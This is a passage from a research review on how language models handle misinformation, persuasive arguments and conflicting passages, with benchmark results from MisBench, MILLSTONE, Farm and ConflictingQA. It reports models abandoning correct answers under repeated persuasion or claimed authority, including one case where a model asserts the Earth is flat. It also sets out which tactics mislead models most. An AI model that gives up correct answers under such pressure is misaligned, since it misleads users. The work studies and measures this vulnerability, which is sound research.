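Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested the effect of style on questions with settled answers. For their benchmark, MisBench, they generated false passages much as Su and colleagues had for CONFLICTBANK, then had Llama-3-70B rewrite them in six styles: a Wikipedia entry, a news report, a science reference, a blog, technical language and confident language. Some questions need one fact, such as which country a person comes from, and others need two, such as where the director of a given film was born.

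They used only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, then repeated each question with a single false passage. The model could choose the right answer, the false answer, an irrelevant answer, "Unsure" or "Not in the option". On the one-fact questions, every model they plotted had a memorization ratio below 20%, so adoption was the usual result, as it was with CONFLICTBANK.

The styles that misled models more depended on the type of question. Passages written like a Wikipedia entry or science reference were more misleading on one-fact questions, while news reports and confident language were more misleading on two-fact questions. Peng and colleagues conclude that formal, objective text misleads more when a model only has to match a fact, and that narrative, subjective text misleads more when it has to reason. They adjusted the ratios to make the differences between styles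 easier to see, so their charts show how the styles rank but not how large the effect is.

Relevance may also explain the one-fact result. Peng and colleagues measured the longest word sequence that each passage shared with its question, as Wan and colleagues had done. They also used a small language model to measure each passage's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

| Style | Shared sequence, one fact | Shared sequence, two facts | Perplexity, one fact |
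|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entry | 3.51 | 3.58 | 6.22 |
| Science reference | 3.48 | 3.51 | 6.63 |
| Technical language | 3.45 | 3.42 | 6.97 |
| News report | 2.71 | 2.32 | 6.95 |
| Blog | 2.76 | 2.48 | 7.34 |
| Confident language | 2.82 | 2.82 | 8.23 |

The two styles that misled models most on one-fact questions were also the most predictable and the closest to the question's wording. Peng and colleagues cite this in support of their finding, but because of it, these passages can't show whether the formal tone had any effect of its own.

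Shared wording can't explain the results on the two-fact questions, though. The formal styles were again closer in wording to the question, but this time the news reports and confident passages misled models more often. Something other than overlap must explain this, unless the differences are too small for the ranking to mean much. A clean test would vary the tone while holding the overlap constant.

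### Arguments on contested issues

Arguments had a larger and clearer effect in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a benchmark that compares a model's answers with and without them. It uses 107 debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopedia Britannica, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. People wrote all of these arguments, without intending to influence a language model. Most of the issues have no agreed right answer, so a change of position isn't necessarily an error.

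They object that the questions in ConflictingQA can bias a model before it reads anything, so they had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each question into a choice between two positions. "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between "a vegetarian diet is beneficial" and "a vegetarian diet is not beneficial". The objection matters more for measuring which position a model favors than for Wan and colleagues' comparison of features, which balanced convincing and unconvincing passages within each answer. A general lean toward "yes" would therefore have affected both kinds of passage equally.

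Triedman and Shmatikov asked each model for its position on an issue with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments against one, and with equal numbers on both sides. They ran every version 15 times with each of six prompts, in random order. They tested five models on all 107 issues, and four more on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues split evenly when it was given no arguments. They favored removal every time when it was given only arguments for removal, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it was given only arguments against. When three arguments supported one side and one supported the other, its answers matched the majority 93.3% of the time if the majority favored removal and 59.4% if the majority opposed it.

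A single opposing argument could matter even more. Llama 3.1 405B took a position against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in every trial with arguments only against it. When the researchers added one argument for the law, the model opposed it in only 6.7% of trials. A fair reader wouldn't normally let one argument outweigh several of similar quality. The model's stored position may have favored the law, in which case one supporting passage could have been enough to return the model to that position. For eight of the nine models, a single argument produced a shift of more than 50% on at least one issue.

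The models were more open to persuasion on some issues than on others. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments. Each of the five models tested on the full benchmark had issues on which even one-sided arguments failed to change its position. Llama 3.1 8B supported a ban on TikTok 12.2% more after reading arguments against a ban. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when it had no arguments, including 83.3% of the time on gun control, but it stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. That suggests the arguments changed how the model interpreted the task, as well as how convincing it found each side.

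The benchmark's overall "open-mindedness" score is less informative than these shifts. For each set of arguments, the score counts the change in the model's position only if its most common answer flips. If a model goes from 67% in favor to 14% after reading three arguments against and one for, the change of 0.53 gets a weight of 2 and adds 1.06 to the total. Triedman and Shmatikov then divide the total by 9 and multiply by 100. Flips caused by balanced arguments get a weight of 3, and those caused by one-sided arguments get a weight of 1. A model can therefore score high by changing sides when the arguments are evenly matched, which looks more like instability than openness. On the full set, scores ranged from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4.

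Different models mostly responded to the same arguments. The median correlation between models' responses to individual arguments was 0.722 within a model family and 0.511 between families. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with correlations of 0.17 at most. An argument that persuades one model therefore has a fair chance of persuading another, but the study doesn't identify which qualities make an argument persuasive.

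### One persuader over several turns

In the best-known test of argument on settled questions, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023, *The Earth is Flat because...*) tried to talk models out of correct answers over several turns of conversation. Their dataset, Farm (short for "Fact to Misinform"), pairs factual questions that the models could answer correctly with persuasive misinformation. The questions were trivial, and Xu and colleagues point out on the project's website that people would easily spot the falsehoods.

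The experiment tests four kinds of appeal. *Repetition* restates the claim, a *logical* appeal gives reasons for it, a *credibility* appeal relies on sources that sound trustworthy, and an *emotional* appeal tries to stir feelings. The persuader always argues for the wrong answer, without opposition. Under this pressure, models could assert that the Earth is flat.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the procedure and ran it on six later models. It works as follows:

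1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question and record its answer.
2. Send a persuasive message for the wrong answer, written in advance by GPT-4o.
3. Ask the question again in a separate prompt that allows only "Yes" or "No", and take the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to its first token. Leave this check out of the conversation, so that it can't influence later turns.
4. Repeat for up to four persuasive turns, then ask openly for a final answer.

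The separate check matters because a model may reject a message in words and still change its answer, or accept the message and keep its answer. The researchers used 420 general-knowledge questions from BoolQ, 368 medical questions from PubMedQA and 448 items from LatentHatred, which asks whether a text is hateful. GPT-4o had answered all of them with at least 95% confidence, but the models under test may have been less sure.

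Their main score, robustness, is the percentage of questions on which a model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth turn. The table gives the scores for the plain re-run, averaged over the four appeals.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
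| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The effect of persuasion depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini gave up a right answer on 16% of the general-knowledge questions and Llama 3.2-3B on nearly 96%. Size doesn't explain the order, since the smaller Qwen model resisted better than the larger one on medicine and hate speech. All six models did worse on medicine than on general knowledge, possibly because their stored medical answers were less firm.

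The scores combine the four appeals, so they don't show whether a logical appeal works better than plain repetition. Several turns often aren't needed, though. Llama 3.2-3B made 82.5% of its changes right after the first message, so its test is close to one with a single supplied passage. GPT-4o-mini took more turns to change, and on general knowledge it usually didn't change at all.

A more recent reasoning model, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, also changed its answer under pressure in conversation. In a transcript in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), it first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then asserted it after the user made the dispute a matter of personal trust. The model said it was "putting it down" and that there was "nothing left to hide behind", which sounds at least partly like role-play. One transcript can't show how often this happens. Retrieved documents rarely put that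 kind of pressure on a model, so the single-message results are more useful for understanding how models respond to supplied text.

### Why style seems weak and persuasion strong

ConflictingQA suggests that the way a text argues has little effect on whether models accept it, while the persuasion experiments suggest that a good argument can lead models to abandon plain facts. Most of the conflict between these findings disappears once it is clear what each study compared.

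In Wan and colleagues' ConflictingQA experiment, every trial has two passages, and the model's answer agrees with exactly one of them. The average win rate is therefore 50%, however easily the model is persuaded. The experiment can detect a difference between two passages, but not how far either one would have moved the model from its own answer. Huang and colleagues measure this by starting with a right answer and adding a case for the wrong one, with nothing on the other side. A model could abandon most of its answers in their test even if tone had no effect on its answers in ConflictingQA.

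The two experiments also change different things. Wan and colleagues told Claude to leave the content alone in most of their style edits, so a passage kept its original reasons, whereas the persuasive messages gave the model a new case for the wrong answer. *MILLSTONE* has contested questions, like ConflictingQA, and includes trials with documents on both sides, but it also measures each model's position without any documents. Compared with that baseline, arguments moved models a great deal. So the contested questions in ConflictingQA don't explain why style looked weak there.

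The type of question still matters, but whether a question is contested or settled is a poor predictor of how firmly a model holds its answer. Models took the same side almost every time on many of the contested ProCon issues. Most of the models in the 2026 re-run abandoned answers to medical questions that GPT-4o had classed as clear.

Style can matter. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rephrase the persuasive messages in a more polite tone, which is the closest thing to a style edit in a test without a rival passage. Across six models and three sets of questions, polite wording made models more resistant than in the plain re-run in 13 of 18 comparisons and less resistant in five. Some of the changes were large. Qwen 2.5-72B's robustness on hate speech rose from 19.6% to 43.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's robustness on medicine fell from 42.9% to 32.4%.

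Adding statistics to the messages had similarly mixed results. Models became more resistant in 11 comparisons and less resistant in seven, including all three for GPT-4o-mini. One human annotator checked the messages and found some statistics that contradicted each other, which may have weakened those messages. GPT-4o may also have changed the reasoning when it changed the tone, so neither comparison perfectly isolates style.

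Differences between the models could explain some of the remaining gap. Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, such as Llama-2 and Vicuna, while Huang and colleagues tested later ones. Neither study ran both kinds of experiment on the same model. The safest interpretation is that giving a model a relevant argument for an answer has a large effect, while rewording that argument has a smaller or less predictable one. Someone trying to get a model to adopt a false claim would do better to address the question directly than to imitate a scientific paper.

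### Who is speaking

A fair reader considers how reliable a source is, so claimed authority might make a model more likely to adopt the same words. Triedman and Shmatikov write that an authoritative source can easily sway a model, but all their arguments came from the same respected website. They didn't test the same arguments from a less respected source, so their results show the effect of the arguments, not of the authority. Wan and colleagues found that adding a fake author's name and phone number didn't help a passage win, but these details do little to show expertise.

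Huang and colleagues tested claimed authority more directly. They added a note that gave the persuader a supervisory role, but did not change the appeals. Four of the six models became less robust on all three sets of questions, by between 0.8 and 13.7 percentage points. Llama 3.3-70B's robustness on general knowledge fell the most, from 45.3% to 31.6%. Llama 3.2-3B hardly changed, because it already abandoned nearly every answer without the note.

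Mistral 7B instead became more robust, going from 8.9% to 27.4% on general knowledge. But its robustness rose by similar amounts when the note described the persuader as "one of us", and when the messages were more polite or had more statistics, so it probably wasn't reacting to authority as such. A supervisor's rank also doesn't show whether the supervisor knows any medicine, so the models that gave in more often had no good reason to.

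Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared how models respond to assertions from the user and from a document, the two sources that matter most in a retrieval system. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense and school-level arithmetic. Each question had 13 versions, which covered no assertion, a right or wrong assertion from either source, and assertions from both sources in every combination of correctness and order. The wording was the same for both sources, so a difference between the two can be attributed to the label.

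To estimate the pull of each source, they fitted a statistical model to the answers:

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β_P·P + U·(δ_U + β_U·U_c) + D·(δ_D + β_D·D_c)

P is 1 if the model gets the question right unaided and 0 if it doesn't. U is 1 if the user makes an assertion, and U_c is 1 if that assertion is correct. D and D_c work the same way for the document. A correct user assertion multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(δ_U + β_U), compared with no user assertion. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct assertion multiplied the odds by 7.9 if it came from the user and 10.5 if it came from the document. Having the right answer in its stored knowledge multiplied them by 70.

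Dividing the user's factor by the document's gives a ratio of 0.75 for GPT-4o. A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence, as it did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The average ratio was 0.895, so the preference for the document was usually modest, but the ratio ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode to 1.55 for Llama 3.1-70B before its training as an assistant.

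Training a model to follow instructions, rather than merely continue text, seems to shift its preference towards documents. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before this training to 0.85 after it, changing a preference for users into one for documents. In Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that the training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they didn't test this.

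The ratio compares the benefit of correct assertions, so it doesn't directly show which speaker is better at spreading a false one. Li and colleagues tested this by taking questions that a model had answered correctly and adding a single wrong assertion. In one comparison, models kept their right answer 41% of the time when the assertion came from a user and 31% when it came from a document, so a false claim was more effective when it was labeled as a document. The gap was smaller for corrections, which models accepted 87% of the time from users and 90% from documents. Outside the experiment, documents may well be right more often than users, which would justify some preference, but the models followed both speakers far too often when the speakers were wrong.

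Wrong assertions reduced a model's confidence more than its answers alone show. On the common-sense questions, they lowered the probability of the right answer by 7.3 bits on average, a factor of about 160. Correct assertions raised it by about 2 bits, a factor of 4. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a probability that is already high can't rise much. When the user and the document disagreed, their effects mostly canceled out.

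The arithmetic questions show that models deferred so readily partly because most had to name an answer immediately, without working it out. Qwen3-8B got only 50% of these questions right this way, and a correct assertion from either speaker multiplied its odds of a right answer by about 16. In thinking mode, where it wrote out its reasoning first, it got 95% right unaided and the factor fell to about 3.3. On the common-sense questions, where thinking barely improved its accuracy, it relied on the document even more in thinking mode than when it answered immediately.

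The label also mattered less when assertions referred to details of the question than when they only stated an answer. With the more detailed assertions, which GPT-4o wrote, the average ratio of user to document influence rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on arithmetic, so it made almost no difference whether an assertion was attributed to a user or a document. The influence of stored knowledge also weakened, from a factor of 25.7 to 13.7 on common sense and from 14.7 to 12.0 on arithmetic.

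These were still short assertions with a generic label, so they can't show how a model would treat a named newspaper or a government agency. Models rank such sources, but repetition can reverse the ranking, as a later section explains. The section on search agents covers how authority and style affect research agents, which choose their own sources on the live web.

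## Preference for stored knowledge when passages disagree

A model that reads a single false passage usually adopts its claim, but in practice another passage may support the model's stored answer. Xie and colleagues tested the simplest case by giving each model two passages together, one that the model had written to support its stored answer and one that ChatGPT had written to support a rival answer. The passages appeared in random order, and the model could choose either answer or "Uncertain".

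ChatGPT's memorization ratio on PopQA was 43.0%, and GPT-4's was 65.4%. Both ratios were below 10% when the prompt contained two contradicting passages and no supporting one. Xie and colleagues concluded that language models have a strong *confirmation bias*, meaning that they favor evidence that agrees with their stored knowledge. The researchers also tested six other models and repeated the experiment with two supporting and two contradicting passages.

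| Model | PopQA, one each | PopQA, two each | StrategyQA, one each | StrategyQA, two each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.0% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 75.4% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| PaLM2 | 56.8% | 53.9% | 55.3% | 65.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 52.3% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 58.4% | 65.1% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama2-70B | 58.4% | 62.9% | 57.8% | 70.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.9% | 56.2% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
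| Vicuna-33B | 51.7% | 75.7% | 53.1% | 54.7% |

On PopQA, the ratio rose for every model except PaLM2 when each side had two passages. Xie and colleagues read this as a bias that grows with the amount of evidence, since the two sides still had equal numbers of passages. But the four-passage test included human-written text, which always supported the correct answer. If a model's stored answer was right, its side gained a genuine Wikipedia passage while the other side gained another made-up one. The results don't separate right stored answers from wrong ones, so part of the rise may come from models favoring better evidence.

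Xie and colleagues found that the preference was stronger for popular subjects, measuring popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% for the most popular subjects. The researchers suggest that facts about these subjects appear more often in training data, which strengthens the model's belief in them.

The order of the passages also mattered, in opposite directions for different models. ChatGPT leaned toward whichever passage came first. Its PopQA ratio was 46.7% when the supporting passage came first and 40.1% when the contradicting one did. PaLM2 and Llama2-7B leaned toward the later passage, and much more heavily. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% with the supporting passage first and 82.8% with it last. Averaged over the two orders, about 75% of Llama2-7B's answers matched the later passage and only 58% matched its stored knowledge, so position had more influence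 than knowledge did. GPT-4 hardly reacted to order, with ratios of 60.9% and 62.7%. (These suggest that its 65.4% is slightly high. The order test has its own random-order figure, 61.9%.)

### Whether "confirmation bias" is the right name

Researchers use "confirmation bias" for several behaviors. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) use it for the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that might refute it. They adapted a psychology experiment in which the participant sees three numbers, proposes other triples to learn whether they fit a hidden rule, and then guesses the rule. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers" can learn more by trying 1, 2, 3 than by trying 8, 10, 12. The eleven models tested often proposed triples that would confirm their guess. Prompts based on techniques that help people raised the average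 success rate from 42% to 56%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the term for models that amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt.

Xie and colleagues supplied the passages, with no user opinion attached, and claim that models give supporting evidence more weight than it deserves. Their comparison can't establish this, because an unbiased reader would also give the stored answer more often once a passage supported it. The rise in ChatGPT's ratio from 3.7% to 43.0% is therefore not enough to show bias. Compared with an even split, 43.0% is a slight preference for the contradicting passage. The average for the eight models was 54.0% on PopQA and 64.7% on StrategyQA.

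An even split is also the wrong standard for a reader with well-founded prior knowledge. If two opposing passages are equally strong, they cancel out under Bayes' rule, and the reader returns to its earlier answer. Xie and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had stuck to its stored answer, so such a reader would have given that answer every time, for a ratio of 100%. By this standard, all eight models gave up their stored answers too easily, which is the opposite of confirmation bias.

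There is a case for 50%, though, because the prompt told the models to answer according to the given information. A model that took this literally would ignore its own knowledge and judge only the texts. Another experiment suggests that the models did roughly this. When ChatGPT saw a single irrelevant passage, it gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time and "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time, although the passage didn't contradict the stored answer. Llama2-7B chose an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. If models were setting their knowledge aside to this extent, GPT-4's 65.4% does need an explanation.

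This may be because the supporting passages had an advantage. The filtering kept only those that had already worked on the model under test, whereas the contradicting passages only had to satisfy a separate classifier. Some contradicting passages failed even when no supporting passages were shown. PaLM2, for example, kept its stored answer 15.8% of the time when given two contradicting passages.

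The models may also have favored passages they wrote themselves. Most models compared their own writing with ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT had written both of the passages it compared. It had the lowest ratio on both sets of questions when there was one passage on each side. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. In a pilot with 1,000 examples, contradicting passages by GPT-4 and ChatGPT were equally convincing, but the pilot didn't test whether a model favors its own text.

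The test with bare answers is stronger evidence of this preference. When the supporting passage consisted of the stored answer alone, ChatGPT gave that answer 43.9% of the time. Repeating what the model has already said adds almost no evidence, so a fair reader would respond much as it did to contradicting text alone. With two contradicting passages, ChatGPT's ratio was under 4%. A single contradicting passage might have had somewhat less effect, but models readily adopted those too. The stored answer was on the list of options in both conditions, so the effect depended on its appearing among the supplied information, not just somewhere in the prompt.

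This suggests that a model drops its stored answer when given a text unless the text also contains that answer, which is a narrower tendency than confirmation bias.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would first measure how probable the model considers its stored answer without any passage. It would then supply two passages of equal strength, in both orders, and measure again:

bias = log odds of the stored answer with both passages − log odds with neither

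A reader that weighs both passages fairly scores zero. Suppose it starts at 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, and the supporting and opposing passages have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. Its final odds are 4 × 3 × 1/3, or 4 to 1 again. A reader with confirmation bias might treat the opposing passage's ratio as 1/2. Its final odds would be 6 to 1, or about 86%, which gives a positive score. A negative score would mean that the reader gave too much weight to the opposing passage.

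Making the passages equally strong is the difficult part. A third party should write both, so that the model isn't judging its own text, and should match them for length, detail and closeness to the question. Both should pass the same filters. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) describes a similar control for programs that select documents. It compares passages that express the same relation, so that a program unaffected by the name in each passage would select each one 50% of the time.

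Even carefully matched passages may still differ in some unnoticed way, so the best control would be to swap the stored answers. Suppose one model has stored Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, another has stored Otto Preminger, and both read the same two passages. If the Preminger passage is better, both models will lean toward it, so stored knowledge can explain only a difference between the models' choices.

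*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) comes closer to a clean test in one respect. Its models started with one document supporting their answer and one opposing it, and then received more. They needed more evidence to change their answers than when they started with only their own knowledge, and they changed them much less often. If the first two documents had canceled out, further opposing documents should have had the same effect as without those two. The models may have given the supporting document too much weight, but a second or third opposing document may also add less than the first. The models were less likely to change their answers when the supporting evidence came first.

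### Stored wrong answers in real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, have stronger evidence that a mention of the stored answer affects how a model reads. They used six collections of questions, each question paired with a real document that contains the answer. The procedure went like this:

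1. Ask the model without the document, and keep only the questions it gets wrong.
2. Drop any answer that the document doesn't actually contradict, such as one that is vague but true.
3. Supply the document and ask again.

In every case, the model's stored answer was wrong and the document corrected it. Models rarely kept the stored answer (1.6% of the time on average for Llama2-7B, 2.2% for Mixtral-8x7B and 3.5% for GPT-3.5). They gave the correct answer 77% to 81% of the time. Many of the other answers marked as errors weren't really about knowledge. Of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct.

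In the rare cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, the stored answer for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show was Beyoncé, and the document named Coldplay as the headliner with Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the stored answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents in these cases, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% of all documents.

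That could be because a document naming several performers is harder to read, so Kortukov and colleagues also altered the documents. When they blanked out part of the stored answer, models kept that answer slightly less often, by at most 1.8 percentage points for the open models. But the models didn't give more correct answers overall, so they were mostly making different mistakes.

The opposite change had a larger effect. The researchers added the wrong stored answer after the document, with the label "Unrelated text". The table shows how often each model gave that answer before and after the addition.

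| Questions | Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% → 12.5% | 1.7% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 3.3% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% → 12.0% | 0.1% → 2.8% | 0.1% → 0.5% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% → 7.6% | 0.5% → 4.5% | 0.5% → 1.1% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% → 11.0% | 6.2% → 16.1% | 12.0% → 21.5% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% → 6.6% | 3.4% → 8.0% | 5.4% → 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% → 7.3% | 1.2% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 2.4% |

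A well-founded prior can't justify these increases, because the model had the same prior in both conditions. The added words were not evidence and were even labeled as text to ignore. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect *parametric bias* and suggest it may explain why Xie and colleagues' models went back to their stored answers. The bare-answer result fits that explanation well.

But the experiment had no control in which the researchers added a wrong answer that the model had not stored. Llama2-7B might copy any plausible name placed just before the question, and its share of correct answers on SQuAD did fall from 90.3% to 77.3%. If an unfamiliar wrong name had the same effect, the cause would be distraction and would have little to do with stored knowledge.

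Outside the experiment, web pages also often contain a model's stored answer. A page about a current officeholder usually names the previous ones, and a model's outdated answer is often one of them. Kortukov and colleagues checked this with FreshQA, a collection of questions whose answers change over time. The models' stored answers appeared on the source page 23% to 33% of the time, and roughly half of those answers were wrong.

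### How firmly the model holds its answer

To some extent, models behave like a reasonable reader, who gives up an uncertain answer more readily than a confident one and demands more evidence for an implausible claim. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that models adopted false values from a document more often when they were less confident in their own answers, and less often when the values were further from the truth.

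Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern in recent models. The table shows how often a model switched to his one-sentence false claim after giving its own answer in the same conversation. He divided the questions into thirds by the popularity of their subjects.

| Model | Least-known subjects | Middle third | Best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
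| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

Popularity made a large difference in every model except Gemini. (GPT-5.5's rate of 94.6% is for the least-known facts, although the same preprint's safety discussion gives it as the rate for well-known ones.) Xie and colleagues interpreted their own popularity result as stronger confirmation bias, but a model that weighs evidence fairly should be more resistant on popular subjects if its own answers about them are more reliable.

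Llama 4 Maverick's results support the more favorable reading. When the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, it adopted the false claim on 83.0% of the questions it had first answered wrong and 56.6% of those it had answered right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier, contrary finding that stronger models trusted their wrong stored answers more than the supplied text.

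Implausible claims were also rejected more often. When Llama 4 Maverick was given claims without its own earlier answer, it rejected one that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. It also rejected one that credited *Breaking Bad*, a series that began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier. Most of the claims it rejected were more ordinary but concerned facts in its stored knowledge.

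Jeripity Venkata uses these results to support a framework with three situations, or "regimes", each with its own main influence on the answer:

| Situation | Main influence |
|---|---|
| The model sees one document | How coherent and assertive the document is |
| The model's own knowledge and a conflicting document are both in play | How firmly the model holds its answer |
| The task specifies which source to use | The task |

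The framework explains why Longpre and colleagues, who used edited passages, found more resistance than Xie and colleagues, who used generated ones. It also implies that lone-passage results shouldn't be compared with mixed-passage ones. However, his experiments support some parts of the framework better than others. He never varied the coherence of a document, so the first row rests on a comparison between older studies. Llama 4 Maverick also didn't fit that row, since its adoption of lone claims fell from 94.7% for the least-known subjects to 72.0% for the best-known. He also sets out to resolve four contradictions in the literature, but one of them compares Xie and colleagues' paper with itself, because the reference for the other side has that paper's identification number.

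The middle row combines two different experiments. Xie and colleagues supplied a passage supporting the stored answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata supplied only the model's earlier answer, which is not evidence. That answer still reduced adoption of false claims. GPT-5.5 adopted 98.4% of them when it saw them alone, 98.2% when the prompt mentioned its earlier answer, and 84.0% when that answer was part of the conversation. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek V3's rate fell from about 96% to 80.2% and then 53.4%. This resembles ChatGPT's return to a bare stored answer, although the conversation version also told the model that a new source disagreed, which may itself have reduced adoption.

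### Different stored answers in different languages

A model's stored answer to a question can also depend on the language of the question. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, translated questions from PopQA and StrategyQA into ten languages and tested six models on them. Without a passage, GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of the PopQA questions correctly in English, 34.4% in Japanese and 26.1% in Bengali.

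They then supplied a true passage and a false one in different languages, and asked the question in one of those languages. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on PopQA.

| GPT-4o-mini's stored answers | Question in the true passage's language | Question in the false passage's language |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 66.0% correct | 29.1% correct |
| Wrong in both languages | 50.1% correct | 11.9% correct |

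(The paper's own caption describes these groups by the truth of the passages, but its text describes them by the model's stored answers, and only that reading fits the numbers.)

Accuracy rose by 16 or 17 points when the model's stored knowledge was correct, and by 37 or 38 when the question was in the true passage's language. The larger gain probably has causes besides the question bringing up a different stored answer. The model had to reply in the language of the question, and only one passage gave the name in that language. A passage in the same language may also seem more relevant, and relevance strongly influences models.

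A better comparison uses questions on which the model's stored answer was right in one of the two languages and wrong in the other. Zhao and colleagues report 24 such comparisons, one for each combination of model, question set and question language. In 22 of them, accuracy was higher when the stored answer was right in the language of the question. The difference was usually under 10 points, and the two groups contained different questions, but the pattern is consistent with a question's language determining which stored answer competes with the passages. A correct stored answer in English therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will resist a false claim when the question is in Bengali.

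### Whether larger models resist more

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models rely more on stored knowledge, but Kortukov and colleagues cite an earlier study of the GPT-3 family in which larger models accepted new information more often. Each comparison below uses models from a single family.

| Study | Models | Supplied text | Larger model's use of stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5, 60 million to 11 billion weights | One edited passage | Higher |
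| Xie and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 and 70 billion | One edited passage | Higher |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 and 70 billion | One generated passage on each side | Equal on PopQA (58.4%), lower on StrategyQA (84.5% → 57.8%) |
| Su and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | One generated passage on each side | Lower |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 and 70 billion | One true document | About equal (1.6% → 2.0%) |
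| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 80 billion | One false passage | About equal on PopQA (15.0% → 14.0%), higher on StrategyQA (28.9% → 46.0%) |

The Llama 2 rows show that the effect of model size varies even within one family. The larger model clearly relied more on its stored answers only when the passage was an edit. It was less easily misled in Kortukov and colleagues' test with "Unrelated text", where the added text raised its use of the wrong stored answer by 4.8 points on average, compared with 7.9 for the smaller model.

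Researchers usually pick questions according to what each model already knows, so models of different sizes are tested on somewhat different questions, which complicates comparisons between them. Kortukov and colleagues kept 6,916 Natural Questions items for Llama2-7B but only 5,161 for Llama2-70B, because the larger model answered more of them correctly unaided. The questions it still got wrong probably concern more obscure facts, and its stored answers to them may be less firm.

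The studies also differ in whether the passage is true. In Kortukov and colleagues' study, any stored answer that a model kept was wrong, whereas in Su and colleagues' study the models' stored answers were all correct. Xie and colleagues mixed the two cases, and Zhao and colleagues measured them separately. In Zhao and colleagues' StrategyQA results, averaged over ten languages, the larger Qwen3 model kept a correct answer against a false passage 46.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the smaller one. It corrected a wrong answer after reading a true passage 80.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the smaller one. The larger model was therefore 17 points better at resisting false passages but less than 6 points worse at accepting corrections. A single memorization ratio would have shown only that it kept its stored answers more often.

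## Following the larger number of passages

*Majority-following* means choosing the answer that more of the supplied passages support. Xie and colleagues tested for it by giving models two passages supporting one answer and one supporting another. The table shows the memorization ratios next to the PopQA result with one passage for each answer.

| Model | PopQA, 1 supporting, 2 contradicting | PopQA, 1 each | PopQA, 2 supporting, 1 contradicting | StrategyQA, 1 supporting, 2 contradicting | StrategyQA, 2 supporting, 1 contradicting |
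|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% | 26.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 69.9% | 52.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 32.5% | 52.3% | 80.4% | 55.1% | 76.3% |
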